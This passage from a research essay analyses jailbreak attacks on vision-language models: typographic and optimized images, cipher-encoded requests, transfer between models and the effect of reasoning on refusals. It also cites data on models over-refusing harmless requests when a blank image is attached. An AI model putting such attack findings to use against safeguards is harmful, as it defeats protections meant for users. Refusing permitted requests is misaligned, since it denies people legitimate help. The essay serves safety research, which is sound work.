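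Aouad and colleagues varied *M* from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), this 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free comparisons, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the square-root formula specifically.

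Something similar could happen with images. The companion study measured the link between embedding distance and ASR only for ordinary changes such as larger type, rotation and blur. An optimized image contains patterns that none of those changes would produce, and an encoder might place the image close to the text because of them, even if the letters are no easier to read. The similarity score would then keep rising while the image became less useful to the attacker. Similar problems can occur with other targets. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) optimized text to reproduce chosen internal states in small language models. A close match did not guarantee the intended behavior, and aiming for a more extreme state could first raise and then lower success.

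However, over-optimization in this sense should mainly make images harder to read, which doesn't readily explain why a model would refuse more. The similarity score is a proxy for legibility, and an attack needs more than legibility to succeed.

### From surrogate to target

The attacker's score can also mislead because it comes from a model other than the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 VLMs. They optimized images to make one VLM, or eight at once, comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the models used in the optimization, but had little or no effect on others. Transfer did not improve when the models shared a visual encoder or language model, or when the images were optimized for much longer.

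The images transferred only between very similar models, and even small differences could weaken the attack. In one experiment, the researchers optimized an image against a VLM trained for one pass through its data. A judge scored that model's answers at about 87.5% for harmful usefulness. With the same image, a version of the VLM trained for three passes scored about 40%, not far above its score of roughly 30% without an attack.

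This explains well why an attack might stop improving, since its score on the surrogates can keep rising as optimization continues while the target's behavior barely changes. It explains less convincingly why the success rate would fall. A change with no useful effect on the target could still lower a high success rate by disturbing the image, but it wouldn't necessarily make the target refuse requests it had complied with before.

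Cisco's images also transferred better than those of Schaeffer and colleagues in at least one respect. Optimization made many of them readable to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o wasn't used in the optimization. This may be because Schaeffer's team needed images that would make a model comply, which may depend on the details of one model's training. Cisco's images only had to look more like their own text, and the features that make letters recognizable are probably similar across encoders. Of the models tested, Qwen3-VL-4B was the most closely related to one of Cisco's surrogates, yet it had two of the five drops in attack success. A mismatch between surrogate and target is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

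Randomness also weakens the guarantee. When a model's answers vary, the guarantee applies only to its probability of complying, and the measured attack success rate can still fall by chance.

### A model with two factors

A simple model can separate reading from refusing. Let *R* now be the chance that the target reads the text in a typographic image and *q* the chance that it refuses once it has read it. If it reads the text and doesn't refuse, the attack succeeds. Misreadings and irrelevant answers count as unread, to keep the model simple. This gives:

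- success = *R*(1 − *q*)
- refusals = *Rq*
- unread = 1 − *R*

Suppose optimization changes *R* to *R*′ and *q* to *q*′. Success rises if *R*′(1 − *q*′) is greater than *R*(1 − *q*), which is the same as:

*R*′/*R* > (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)

The left side is the factor by which the chance of reading, *R*, grows, and the right side is the factor by which the chance of complying after reading, 1 − *q*, shrinks. Success rises only while the first factor is larger than the second. If the model reads twice as many images but is half as likely to comply with what it reads, success stays the same.

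When *q* is constant, the right side equals 1, and any increase in *R* raises successes and refusals by the same proportion. Refusals can therefore rise without the model becoming stricter about the requests it reads, but successes can fall only if *q* rises or the model reads fewer images than before.

Two invented examples show how this can happen. One image starts out hard to read, and the other is almost always legible:

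| Illustration | *R* | *q* | Success | Refusals | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read, before | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Hard to read, after | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Mostly legible, before | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Mostly legible, after | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

In the hard-to-read case, the chance of reading quadruples, but the chance of complying after reading shrinks by a factor of 6, from 0.30 to 0.05, so success drops by a third. Refusals increase more than fivefold. If *q* had stayed at 0.70, success would have risen to 0.24 and refusals to 0.56.

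In the mostly legible case, *R* has almost no room to grow, so a small increase in *q* is enough to reduce success. The break-even value of *q* is 0.05, compared with 0.925 in the hard-to-read case. This would help explain why attack success fell in Cisco's results only where the baseline was high. A model that already complies with most requests must already be reading them, so making them more legible can add little.

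The model separates the two clearest cases in Cisco's counts. For GPT-4o with 6-pixel type, *R* rises from 20% to 58%, while *q* falls from 100% to 97%. The initial *q* is 100% because of how the researchers selected the images. For Mistral under triple degradation, *R* stays at 88% and *q* rises from 2% to 16%, so the whole change is in how Mistral responded to text it seemed able to read.

The model doesn't explain why *q* changes. The newly legible requests may differ from the others. Suppose 100 images match the hard-to-read case. Before optimization, the AI model reads 20, refuses 14 and complies with 6. Afterwards it reads 80. If it refuses all 60 of the newly legible requests and responds to the original 20 as before, it will refuse 74 of the 80, and *q* will rise from 0.7 to 0.925.

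But there would still be six successes. For that number to fall to four, at least two requests that previously worked must have stopped working. Newly legible requests can therefore account for a large rise in refusals, but they can't reduce the number of successes. If successes fall by more than chance would explain, the optimization must have changed how the model responds to some requests it previously answered.

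The explanations suggested for Mistral apply here too. The model may at first have read only part of a request, or the changed pixels may have disturbed its decision. The optimization may also have made some of the text harder to read, which would lower *R* for those images even if the average went up. The two-factor model treats reading as all or nothing, so it can't distinguish partial reading from a change in how the AI model judges a request.

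### What the optimization leaves out of its score

The attacker's choice of score determines which of the two factors the search can control. The change in success is the gain from better reading minus the loss from additional refusals:

change in success = (1 − *q*)(*R*′ − *R*) − *R*′(*q*′ − *q*)

In the hard-to-read illustration, better reading raises attack success by 18 percentage points, and additional refusals lower it by 20. In the mostly legible one, better reading raises it by about 3 points, and additional refusals lower it by about 12.

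If the search optimizes for a compliant answer, both parts of this sum affect its score. Clearer text raises the score if it leads to compliance, and a change that provokes a refusal lowers it. The search therefore tends to discard changes that provoke refusals, at least from the model it is using. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals become less frequent as this kind of search continues, but that many common strategies barely affect how harmful the answers are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found no clear connection between the stage of optimization and how harmful people considered the answers.

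When the search optimizes for meaning, nothing in the score discourages refusals. This may not matter much while many images are illegible, because improving *R* can outweigh a moderate increase in *q*. Once the target can read nearly every image, further optimization can barely raise *R*, and the search neither measures nor corrects any effect it has on *q*.

Because the objective ignores refusals, optimizing for it could make them more or less frequent, and both happened in Cisco's results. One reason to expect more refusals is that developers train models to refuse requests because of their harmful meaning, which the search was designed to make clearer. As an image becomes a better representation of a harmful request, it may also come closer to the examples that the model learned to refuse.

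Even a score that refers to refusals may affect results less than its designer intended. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) reports that reversing the score in one such search, so that it favored inputs predicted to increase refusals, changed the success rate on a small language model by at most five percentage points. The name of an objective is therefore weak evidence of what caused a result. To find out whether Cisco's similarity score caused Mistral's refusals, researchers would need to vary how strongly they optimized it and record legibility and refusals separately at each step. If refusals rose only as the text became easier to read, that would suggest the model was responding to the text's meaning, whereas a rise with no change in legibility would more likely be caused by something else in the image.

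## Does a harmful request draw more refusals when it is easier to read or decode?

The new refusals in Cisco's experiment might have been a side effect of the optimization. Other experiments have made harmful requests easier or harder to understand without optimizing them for clarity. They changed the font size, showed the same words as text or as an image, encoded the words, or let a model reason for longer.

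If a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, it should rarely refuse or give a harmful answer when it can't understand the request. Once it understands, it could do either. A stronger claim is that refusals keep increasing as an already readable request becomes clearer.

### Larger type

Balakrishnan and colleagues also gave the prompts from their type-size study to the same four models as plain text. These are the attack success rates for six of the twelve sizes and for text:

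| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Plain text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

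Every model's rate rises most between 6 and 10 pixels, where the researchers think the models begin to read the text reliably. At larger sizes, Mistral's rate stays between 72.6% and 75.5% and GPT-4o's between 5.7% and 7.7%, while Qwen's rises gradually by a few points.

If refusals kept rising with clarity, these curves should eventually bend down. Only Claude's clearly does, from 21.6% at 10 pixels to 16.4% at 20 pixels, and part of that fall may be luck. Another measurement at 20 pixels gave 18.0%, and the average over the nine sizes above 10 pixels is 17.8%. The 3.8-point gap between that average and the 10-pixel rate is nearly three times the standard error for 1,000 prompts, about 1.3 points. But the 10-pixel rate is the highest of twelve, so it is more likely to be high by chance. The fall is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 20-point rise before it.

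The study doesn't show whether refusals caused the fall. If they did, Claude may have only partly read some requests at 10 pixels, as Mistral may have done with its degraded images.

### From averages to a single image

Each of the study's correlations between embedding distance and attack success rate across type sizes (−0.71 to −0.93) rests on only twelve points, and each point is an average over 1,000 prompts. The two smallest sizes have a large influence. Leaving them out and recalculating from the published averages gives very different results for the JinaCLIP encoder:

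| Model | Correlation, all twelve sizes | Correlation, 10 pixels and above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 |

For Claude, the relationship reverses among the larger sizes, where success is lower when the distance is smaller. This reversal depends heavily on the 10-pixel result, and without it the correlation drops to +0.40. With ten points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the other three values are compatible with no relationship. The distance seems to separate legible from illegible text well, but it seems much less informative once the text is legible.

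The researchers also altered the 20-pixel images in nine ways, including blur, rotation and inverted colors. Across these and the unaltered images, the correlations ranged from −0.63, which narrowly missed statistical significance, to −0.99. But some conditions don't fit the pattern. Random noise brought the images closer to their text than any other condition, but it didn't raise the success rate for any model. Moderate blur increased the distance slightly more than a 30-degree rotation did, yet Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred requests and only 37.7% of the rotated ones. The rotation made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

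Averages also don't show what happens to individual requests. Between 10 and 20 pixels, the number of requests that worked on Claude fell from 216 to 164. That could mean that 52 requests stopped working and nothing else changed, or that 150 stopped working and 98 others started.

Comparing requests can give the opposite result from comparing sizes. Among the collection's four types of prompt at 20 pixels, the two whose images were closest to their text succeeded with Claude 12.9% and 11.4% of the time, while the two furthest from their text succeeded 19.2% and 21.0% of the time. The more distant types succeeded more often, probably because the types differ in wording. A low distance therefore doesn't mean a particular image will succeed, and the correlation can't predict whether making that image clearer will lead to compliance or refusal.

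### Plain text and pictures of text

Plain text is usually the clearest form for a request to a model. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on knowledge questions presented as text and as images, and their accuracy was 15.2 percentage points lower on average with images. If greater clarity led to more refusals, attacks should succeed less often as text than as images.

In Cisco's study, harmful prompts succeeded more often as text than as images. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the prompts as text but at most 7.7% as images, and Claude complied with 46.6% as text but at most 21.6% as images. Illegible images probably don't explain such large gaps, because beyond a certain size, larger type no longer increased either model's compliance.

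In their blog post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues say GPT-4o and Claude have the strongest safety filtering. They suggest that Mistral and Qwen have weaker safety alignment for images, because attacks on those models worked nearly as well in images as in text. But similar success rates show only that a model treats text and images alike. Mistral complied with 85% of the prompts when they were given as text, so its weakness isn't specific to images.

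The choice of prompts may explain much of the gap between text and images. The prompts came from a collection of text-based attacks, and 229 of them contained the optimized strings that lost most of their effect on GPT-4o when shown as images. At 20 pixels, these 229 prompts account for about 58% of GPT-4o's gap and 39% of Claude's. Without them, GPT-4o would still have complied with about 23% of the prompts as text and 8% as images, and Claude with 43% and 20%. Some of the remaining prompts may use wording that works better as text, and Cisco's results can't separate the effect of such wording from stricter treatment of images.

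Plainly worded requests give a different result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured refusals directly in ten open models. They presented 472 harmful aims as text, as pictures of text, and as pictures of a harmful subject. With each picture, the model received the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown:

| What the model received | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
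|---|---|---|
| Harmful request as text, no image | 92.6% | 79.2–99.6% |
| Neutral question with a picture of harmful text | 87.5% | 61.7–100% |
| Neutral question with a picture of a harmful subject | 65.3% | 10.4–93.4% |

Eight of the ten models refused plain text more often than pictures of text, and all ten refused pictures of text more often than pictures of a harmful subject. One would expect this ordering if refusals depended on how easily a model could extract harmful words. However, the question changed along with the form of the request, so the comparison isn't perfect.

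Another experiment on open models also found that harmful requests succeeded less often as text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) turned harmful instructions into images and tested them on three models. Attack success was on average 11.6 percentage points higher than with text alone, and 6.99 points higher than across all four baselines, three of which already included an image.

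These results suggest that safety training on text carries over to pictures of text, but often incompletely. Li and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' neurons, the individual numerical features that a network computes. They identified an average of 88 neurons per model whose activity drove refusals of harmful text. Suppressing these neurons was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusals across the image conditions as well. Using the same search, they found at most nine comparable neurons for harmful pictures. A model may therefore refuse a picture of text mainly by extracting the words and using what it learned from text.

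GPT-4o and Claude might have had additional safety training on images, which would explain why they refused Cisco's prompts more often as images. Neither study of open models tested GPT-4o or Claude for refusals, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts. Either way, a request can be easy to read but worded so that its harm is harder to recognize, which makes the model less likely to refuse it.

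### Encoded requests

Codes provide a cleaner test of understanding, because a researcher can check whether a model recovered the original text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models to decode harmless texts and harmful requests. The models only had to recover the text, not carry out the request. These are the shares that three of the models decoded perfectly:

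| Model and code | Harmless texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar cipher | 99% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse code | 95% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bacon cipher | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Caesar cipher | 90% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, Morse code | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, Bacon cipher | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Caesar cipher | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Morse code | 0% | 0% |

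Claude held back on harmful requests only when they were in codes it could decode. It couldn't decode the Bacon cipher, whatever the content, and Gemini failed on nearly everything. A model that can't decode a request can't respond to its meaning, so the request doesn't work as an attack.

A lower score doesn't always mean the model refused. Maskey and colleagues also scored how similar each answer was to the original text, letter by letter. On the Caesar cipher, Claude's similarity score fell from 1.00 on harmless texts to 0.70 on harmful requests, so many answers must have been very different from the original, as a refusal would be. GPT-4o's fell only to 0.97, which suggests small mistakes rather than refusals. With Morse code, GPT-4o decoded harmful requests as often as harmless texts, so it evidently understood them and didn't refuse. That may be reasonable when the task is only to decode.

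Filters also depend on whether text is in a form they can interpret. Maskey and colleagues added Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, to GPT-4o. When the filter checked the encoded input, GPT-4o still decoded 41% of the harmful requests perfectly, compared with 42% without a filter. When the filter checked the decoded output instead, the figure fell to 5%. This drop came from blocks by the filter rather than refusals by GPT-4o.

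The models in that experiment are now old. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable Claude models could decode text that a smaller one could not, so current models can probably read more codes than those older models could. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) supports the link between decoding text and recognizing that it is harmful. Detectors that examined a model's internal activity could identify encoded harmful content only after the model had learned to decode it.

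A model that can decode a request may still fail to refuse it if the harmful aim is implied. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful aims stated outright with ones the model had to infer. In short inputs, 15 models avoided fulfilling 100% of the stated aims but only about 55% of the inferred ones.

A model can apparently piece together what a request means without treating it as something to refuse. In the longest inputs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly inferred 95% to 100% of comparable harmless aims, but it avoided fulfilling only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones. Failure to work out the aim therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason it fulfilled the rest.

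The internal structure of language models makes such a separation plausible. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed about 0.001% or less of the parameters in several models. The models became much less able to produce harmful answers but could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks.

### More time to reason

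Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps give a model more opportunity to interpret a difficult request and to identify it as one it should not comply with.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the models had to solve a math problem and ignore a passage in which an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate usually fell toward zero.

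For one goal, the attacker wanted the model to multiply the correct answer by seven. The attack failed when the model did very little reasoning, worked when it did a bit more, and failed again when it did much more. This goal requires the model to solve the problem and then do another calculation, and the researchers believe that the first failure happened because the model had too little computation to follow the attacker's instructions fully.

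The resulting curve resembles the one for Claude across type sizes. But the model resisted this attack by solving the original problem, not by refusing a harmful request. The similarity shows that a model's greater understanding can help an attacker at first and the defense later, but it doesn't show that the same process happens with images.

More reasoning had mixed results for harmful requests. Resistance to a collection of known attacks rose almost steadily. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. But more reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could freely rephrase requests. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to rephrasings that no longer clearly broke the rules.

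As with embedding distance, the trend across reasoning levels didn't predict the differences between answers within a level. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. Some of these long chains of reasoning seemed to be unproductive loops.

Later work on other models suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on how obvious the harm is. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning limit of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of instructions hidden in data to ignoring about 75%, but refusals of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every limit.

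A model may not need extended reasoning to understand a plainly harmful request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether four open models would refuse, using the models' internal state at the first token of reasoning. It was 76% to 88% accurate, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of refusals and compliant answers. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual response for at most 30% of prompts, and no model refused both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones as a result.

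Reasoning made more difference when models had to infer the harm. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b on requests with an implied harmful aim:

| Reasoning effort | Safe answers | Failures to recognize the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% |

These figures fit the idea that models recognize harm before they refuse. However, the researchers classified the failures by reading the model's reasoning, so the figures don't prove that better recognition caused the safer answers. The content of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. On one set of attacks in *RAPO* (2026), safety-related sentences made up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded.

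### Does understanding come first?

The evidence fits the first half of "understanding comes first, refusal second" well. Attacks rarely worked on GPT-4o or Claude when the text was in 6-pixel type, encoded requests had no effect on models that couldn't decode them, and one attack on OpenAI's models failed until they had enough computation to follow it. In each case, the model understood too little for the attack to work, even without a refusal.

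Making a harmful request easier to read or decode does not reliably draw more refusals, because understanding the request also makes compliance possible, as in the two-factor model. Larger type mostly led to more compliance, and for three of the four models compliance did not clearly fall as the type grew further. More reasoning led to more refusals when a model had to infer the harm but made little difference when the harm was plain.

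The pattern of clearer harmful requests drawing more refusals holds least well in the comparison between text and images. The open models mostly refused the clearer form more often, but GPT-4o and Claude complied with it more often, so the pattern is not a general rule.

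## Do new refusals mean that the model has recognized harm?

A model that starts refusing a request may have recognized that the request is harmful, or it may have become more likely to refuse requests in general. Either could explain Cisco's new refusals.

If recognition is the explanation, optimization made it easier for the model to identify what the request asked for, and its safety training then worked as intended. If the refusal threshold moved, the changed pixels made the model refuse on weaker evidence of harm, so it would also refuse some harmless requests that it used to answer. Testing on harmless requests can therefore distinguish the two explanations, while testing only on harmful ones can't, because refusals could increase in either case.

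### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory puts numbers on this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the evidence is how harmful a request appears, and the report is a refusal. The calculation needs two rates:

- *H*, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses
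- *F*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses

A function called *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

- sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages for harmful and harmless requests on the scale of evidence. It is 0 if the model refuses both equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a lower *c* means more refusals overall. Both formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests.

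Zhang and colleagues used these measures in their study of blank images. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones when it received only text. With a blank white image attached, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. The *z* values are 1.287 and −0.253 for text, and 1.852 and 0.646 with the image, so:

- text only: *d*′ = 1.287 + 0.253 = 1.54, and *c* = −(1.287 − 0.253)/2 = −0.52
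- blank image: *d*′ = 1.852 − 0.646 = 1.21, and *c* = −(1.852 + 0.646)/2 = −1.25

The criterion moved by 0.73 toward refusal. Sensitivity fell by about a third of a standard deviation, so the model's refusals separated harmful from harmless requests less well. Someone who tested only harmful requests would have seen refusals rise by almost seven points and might have concluded that the image made the model safer.

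The same rise in harmful refusals could have come about in other ways. The two middle rows of this table are invented:

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (measured) | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.54 | −0.52 |
| If only recognition had improved | 96.8% | 40.0% | 2.11 | −0.80 |
| If only the threshold had moved | 96.8% | 62.2% | 1.54 | −1.08 |
| Blank image (measured) | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.21 | −1.25 |

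A fall in *c* alone does not show that the threshold moved. Because *c* is measured from the midpoint between harmless and harmful requests, it also falls when only recognition improves and harmful requests move further along the scale. Better recognition should raise *d*′, while lowering the threshold alone leaves *d*′ unchanged and increases refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

We can't use *H* and *F* alone to tell whether an image lowered the threshold or made every request look more harmful by the same amount, because both would change the rates in exactly the same way. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

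Experiments on text models suggest that the threshold is easy to shift. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, but kept the users' requests the same. All 13 models had a lower threshold when the instructions emphasized refusing unsafe requests than when they emphasized answering (average *c* of 0.30 versus 0.55). After allowing for other factors, the type of instruction explained about 29% of the remaining variation in *c* but only 8% of that in *d*′. More explicit instructions made models more willing to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The results for the three most advanced models are less certain because each received at most 30 requests in this part of the study.

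*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tried to bias language models' judgments toward one answer. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, but sensitivity did so in only three. So a rise in refusals of harmful requests is weak evidence that a model has become better at recognizing harm, unless someone has also measured its refusals of harmless requests.

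### An image with nothing in it

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open VLMs from nine families, running five of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting received 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones from the public collection OR-Bench. The harmless requests sound risky. One, for example, is about creating an online persona for a harmless prank. Models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the harmless requests when given them as text, so the rate had room to rise or fall. None of the requests mentioned an image.

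The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the shift excluded zero. It made ten settings stricter and seven looser. These are some of the results, with positive shifts toward refusal:

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in *d*′ | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% |
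| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | +0.38 | +0.04 | 94.0% → 97.6% | 46.9% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | +0.03 (unclear) | −0.19 | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, they changed in the same direction. Better recognition alone would not cause this. Sensitivity did not change clearly in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

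The result doesn't depend much on which model judged the answers. A different judge model agreed on 95.3% of the labels, and its labels showed a clear shift in 18 settings, compared with 17 originally. Of those original 17 shifts, 16 remained clear under a stricter standard that accounts for making 22 comparisons.

Nobody knows why a particular model becomes stricter or looser. Model family and size alone don't explain it, since the Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount. The same InternVL3.5-8B model became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on.

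Photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Zhang and colleagues attached one fixed photograph to every request, and in another run rotated through 20 everyday photographs. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the fixed photograph and 0.93 with those from the rotating photographs. The researchers also varied the size and number of blank images in 17 settings. In the 15 with a clear original shift, no variation reversed its direction. Where a smaller image was possible, it usually produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift.

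An image also makes the input longer, so the researchers compared it with neutral filler text containing the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did, or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so the added length could explain those shifts. But for most of the models, the presence of an image seems to matter more than either its content or the added length.

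Li and colleagues concluded that refusals depend mainly on the text of a request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues present their results as a refutation, but the two teams' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Both teams attached a blank image to harmful requests and found almost the same small rise in refusals. In Li's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rose from 97.0% to 98.5%. Zhang's team also found a rise of 27 points for harmless requests. Because the model already refused nearly every harmful request, its refusal rate on those could rise very little even if the image lowered its threshold for refusing. The text may largely determine how a model responds to plainly harmful requests, while an image can change its response to borderline ones.

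### From recognizing harm to refusing

A language model processes an input by computing a long list of numbers for each token and updating that list layer by layer. These lists are the model's internal states. Researchers call a pattern of numbers a direction if adding it to these states changes one aspect of the model's behavior.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open chat models. They compared each model's average internal state on harmful instructions with its average on harmless ones. Adding the difference to the models' internal states made them refuse harmless instructions, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

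In these interventions, the researchers changed the internal states and observed what happened. The results show that the direction can cause refusals, but not what it represents. It might represent harmfulness, with refusal as a consequence, or only the act of refusing.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct signals inside a model. The researchers compared internal states at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole input, after a few standard tokens that mark where the model's answer begins. Their instructions included harmful ones that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. The internal states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the input. In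 the Llama 2 model, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1.

The grouping is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which the researchers take as a sign that the model's judgment of the request hadn't changed.

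That last inference is weaker than it looks. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of their paper that the researchers posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that mean refusal. If so, it could produce a "No" whatever the model's judgment was. The evidence from the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because that direction made the model answer "Certainly" here, even though it makes the model refuse when it receives the request alone.

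If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. It can also represent a request as harmful and answer anyway, which Zhao's team found with some attacks. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. So neither a new refusal nor compliance proves whether the model has recognized harm.

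The two signals are still connected. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It examined which features drove refusals in seven categories of harmful request. It called the features common to all seven categories "refusal features" and those specific to some categories "harm features".

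Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, even though the random set was a hundred times larger. This intervention is the best evidence here that recognizing harm can cause a refusal. It's less certain that each feature is labeled correctly, since the researchers classified the features by how widely they mattered. About half of the refusal activity remained, so other parts of the model must contribute to it.

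*HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the two signals as a weakness and proposes a training method to couple them more tightly. If the method works as intended, a refusal from a model trained with it should be better evidence that the model recognized harm than a refusal from most current models.

### How an image affects these steps

Harmful words in a picture can make a model refuse even when the accompanying question is harmless. Li and colleagues paired pictures of harmful text with unrelated, harmless questions. The ten models refused between 10.6% and 59.9% of these inputs, compared with 0.9% to 6.1% of the questions alone. Eight of the ten refused less often when the picture showed a harmful subject instead of harmful text. Because the questions were harmless, the harmful words probably caused most of the added refusals, which supports the view that the models recognized harm.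 However, some of the increase may come from attaching any image at all, especially in Qwen3-VL-2B, which had the highest refusal rate.

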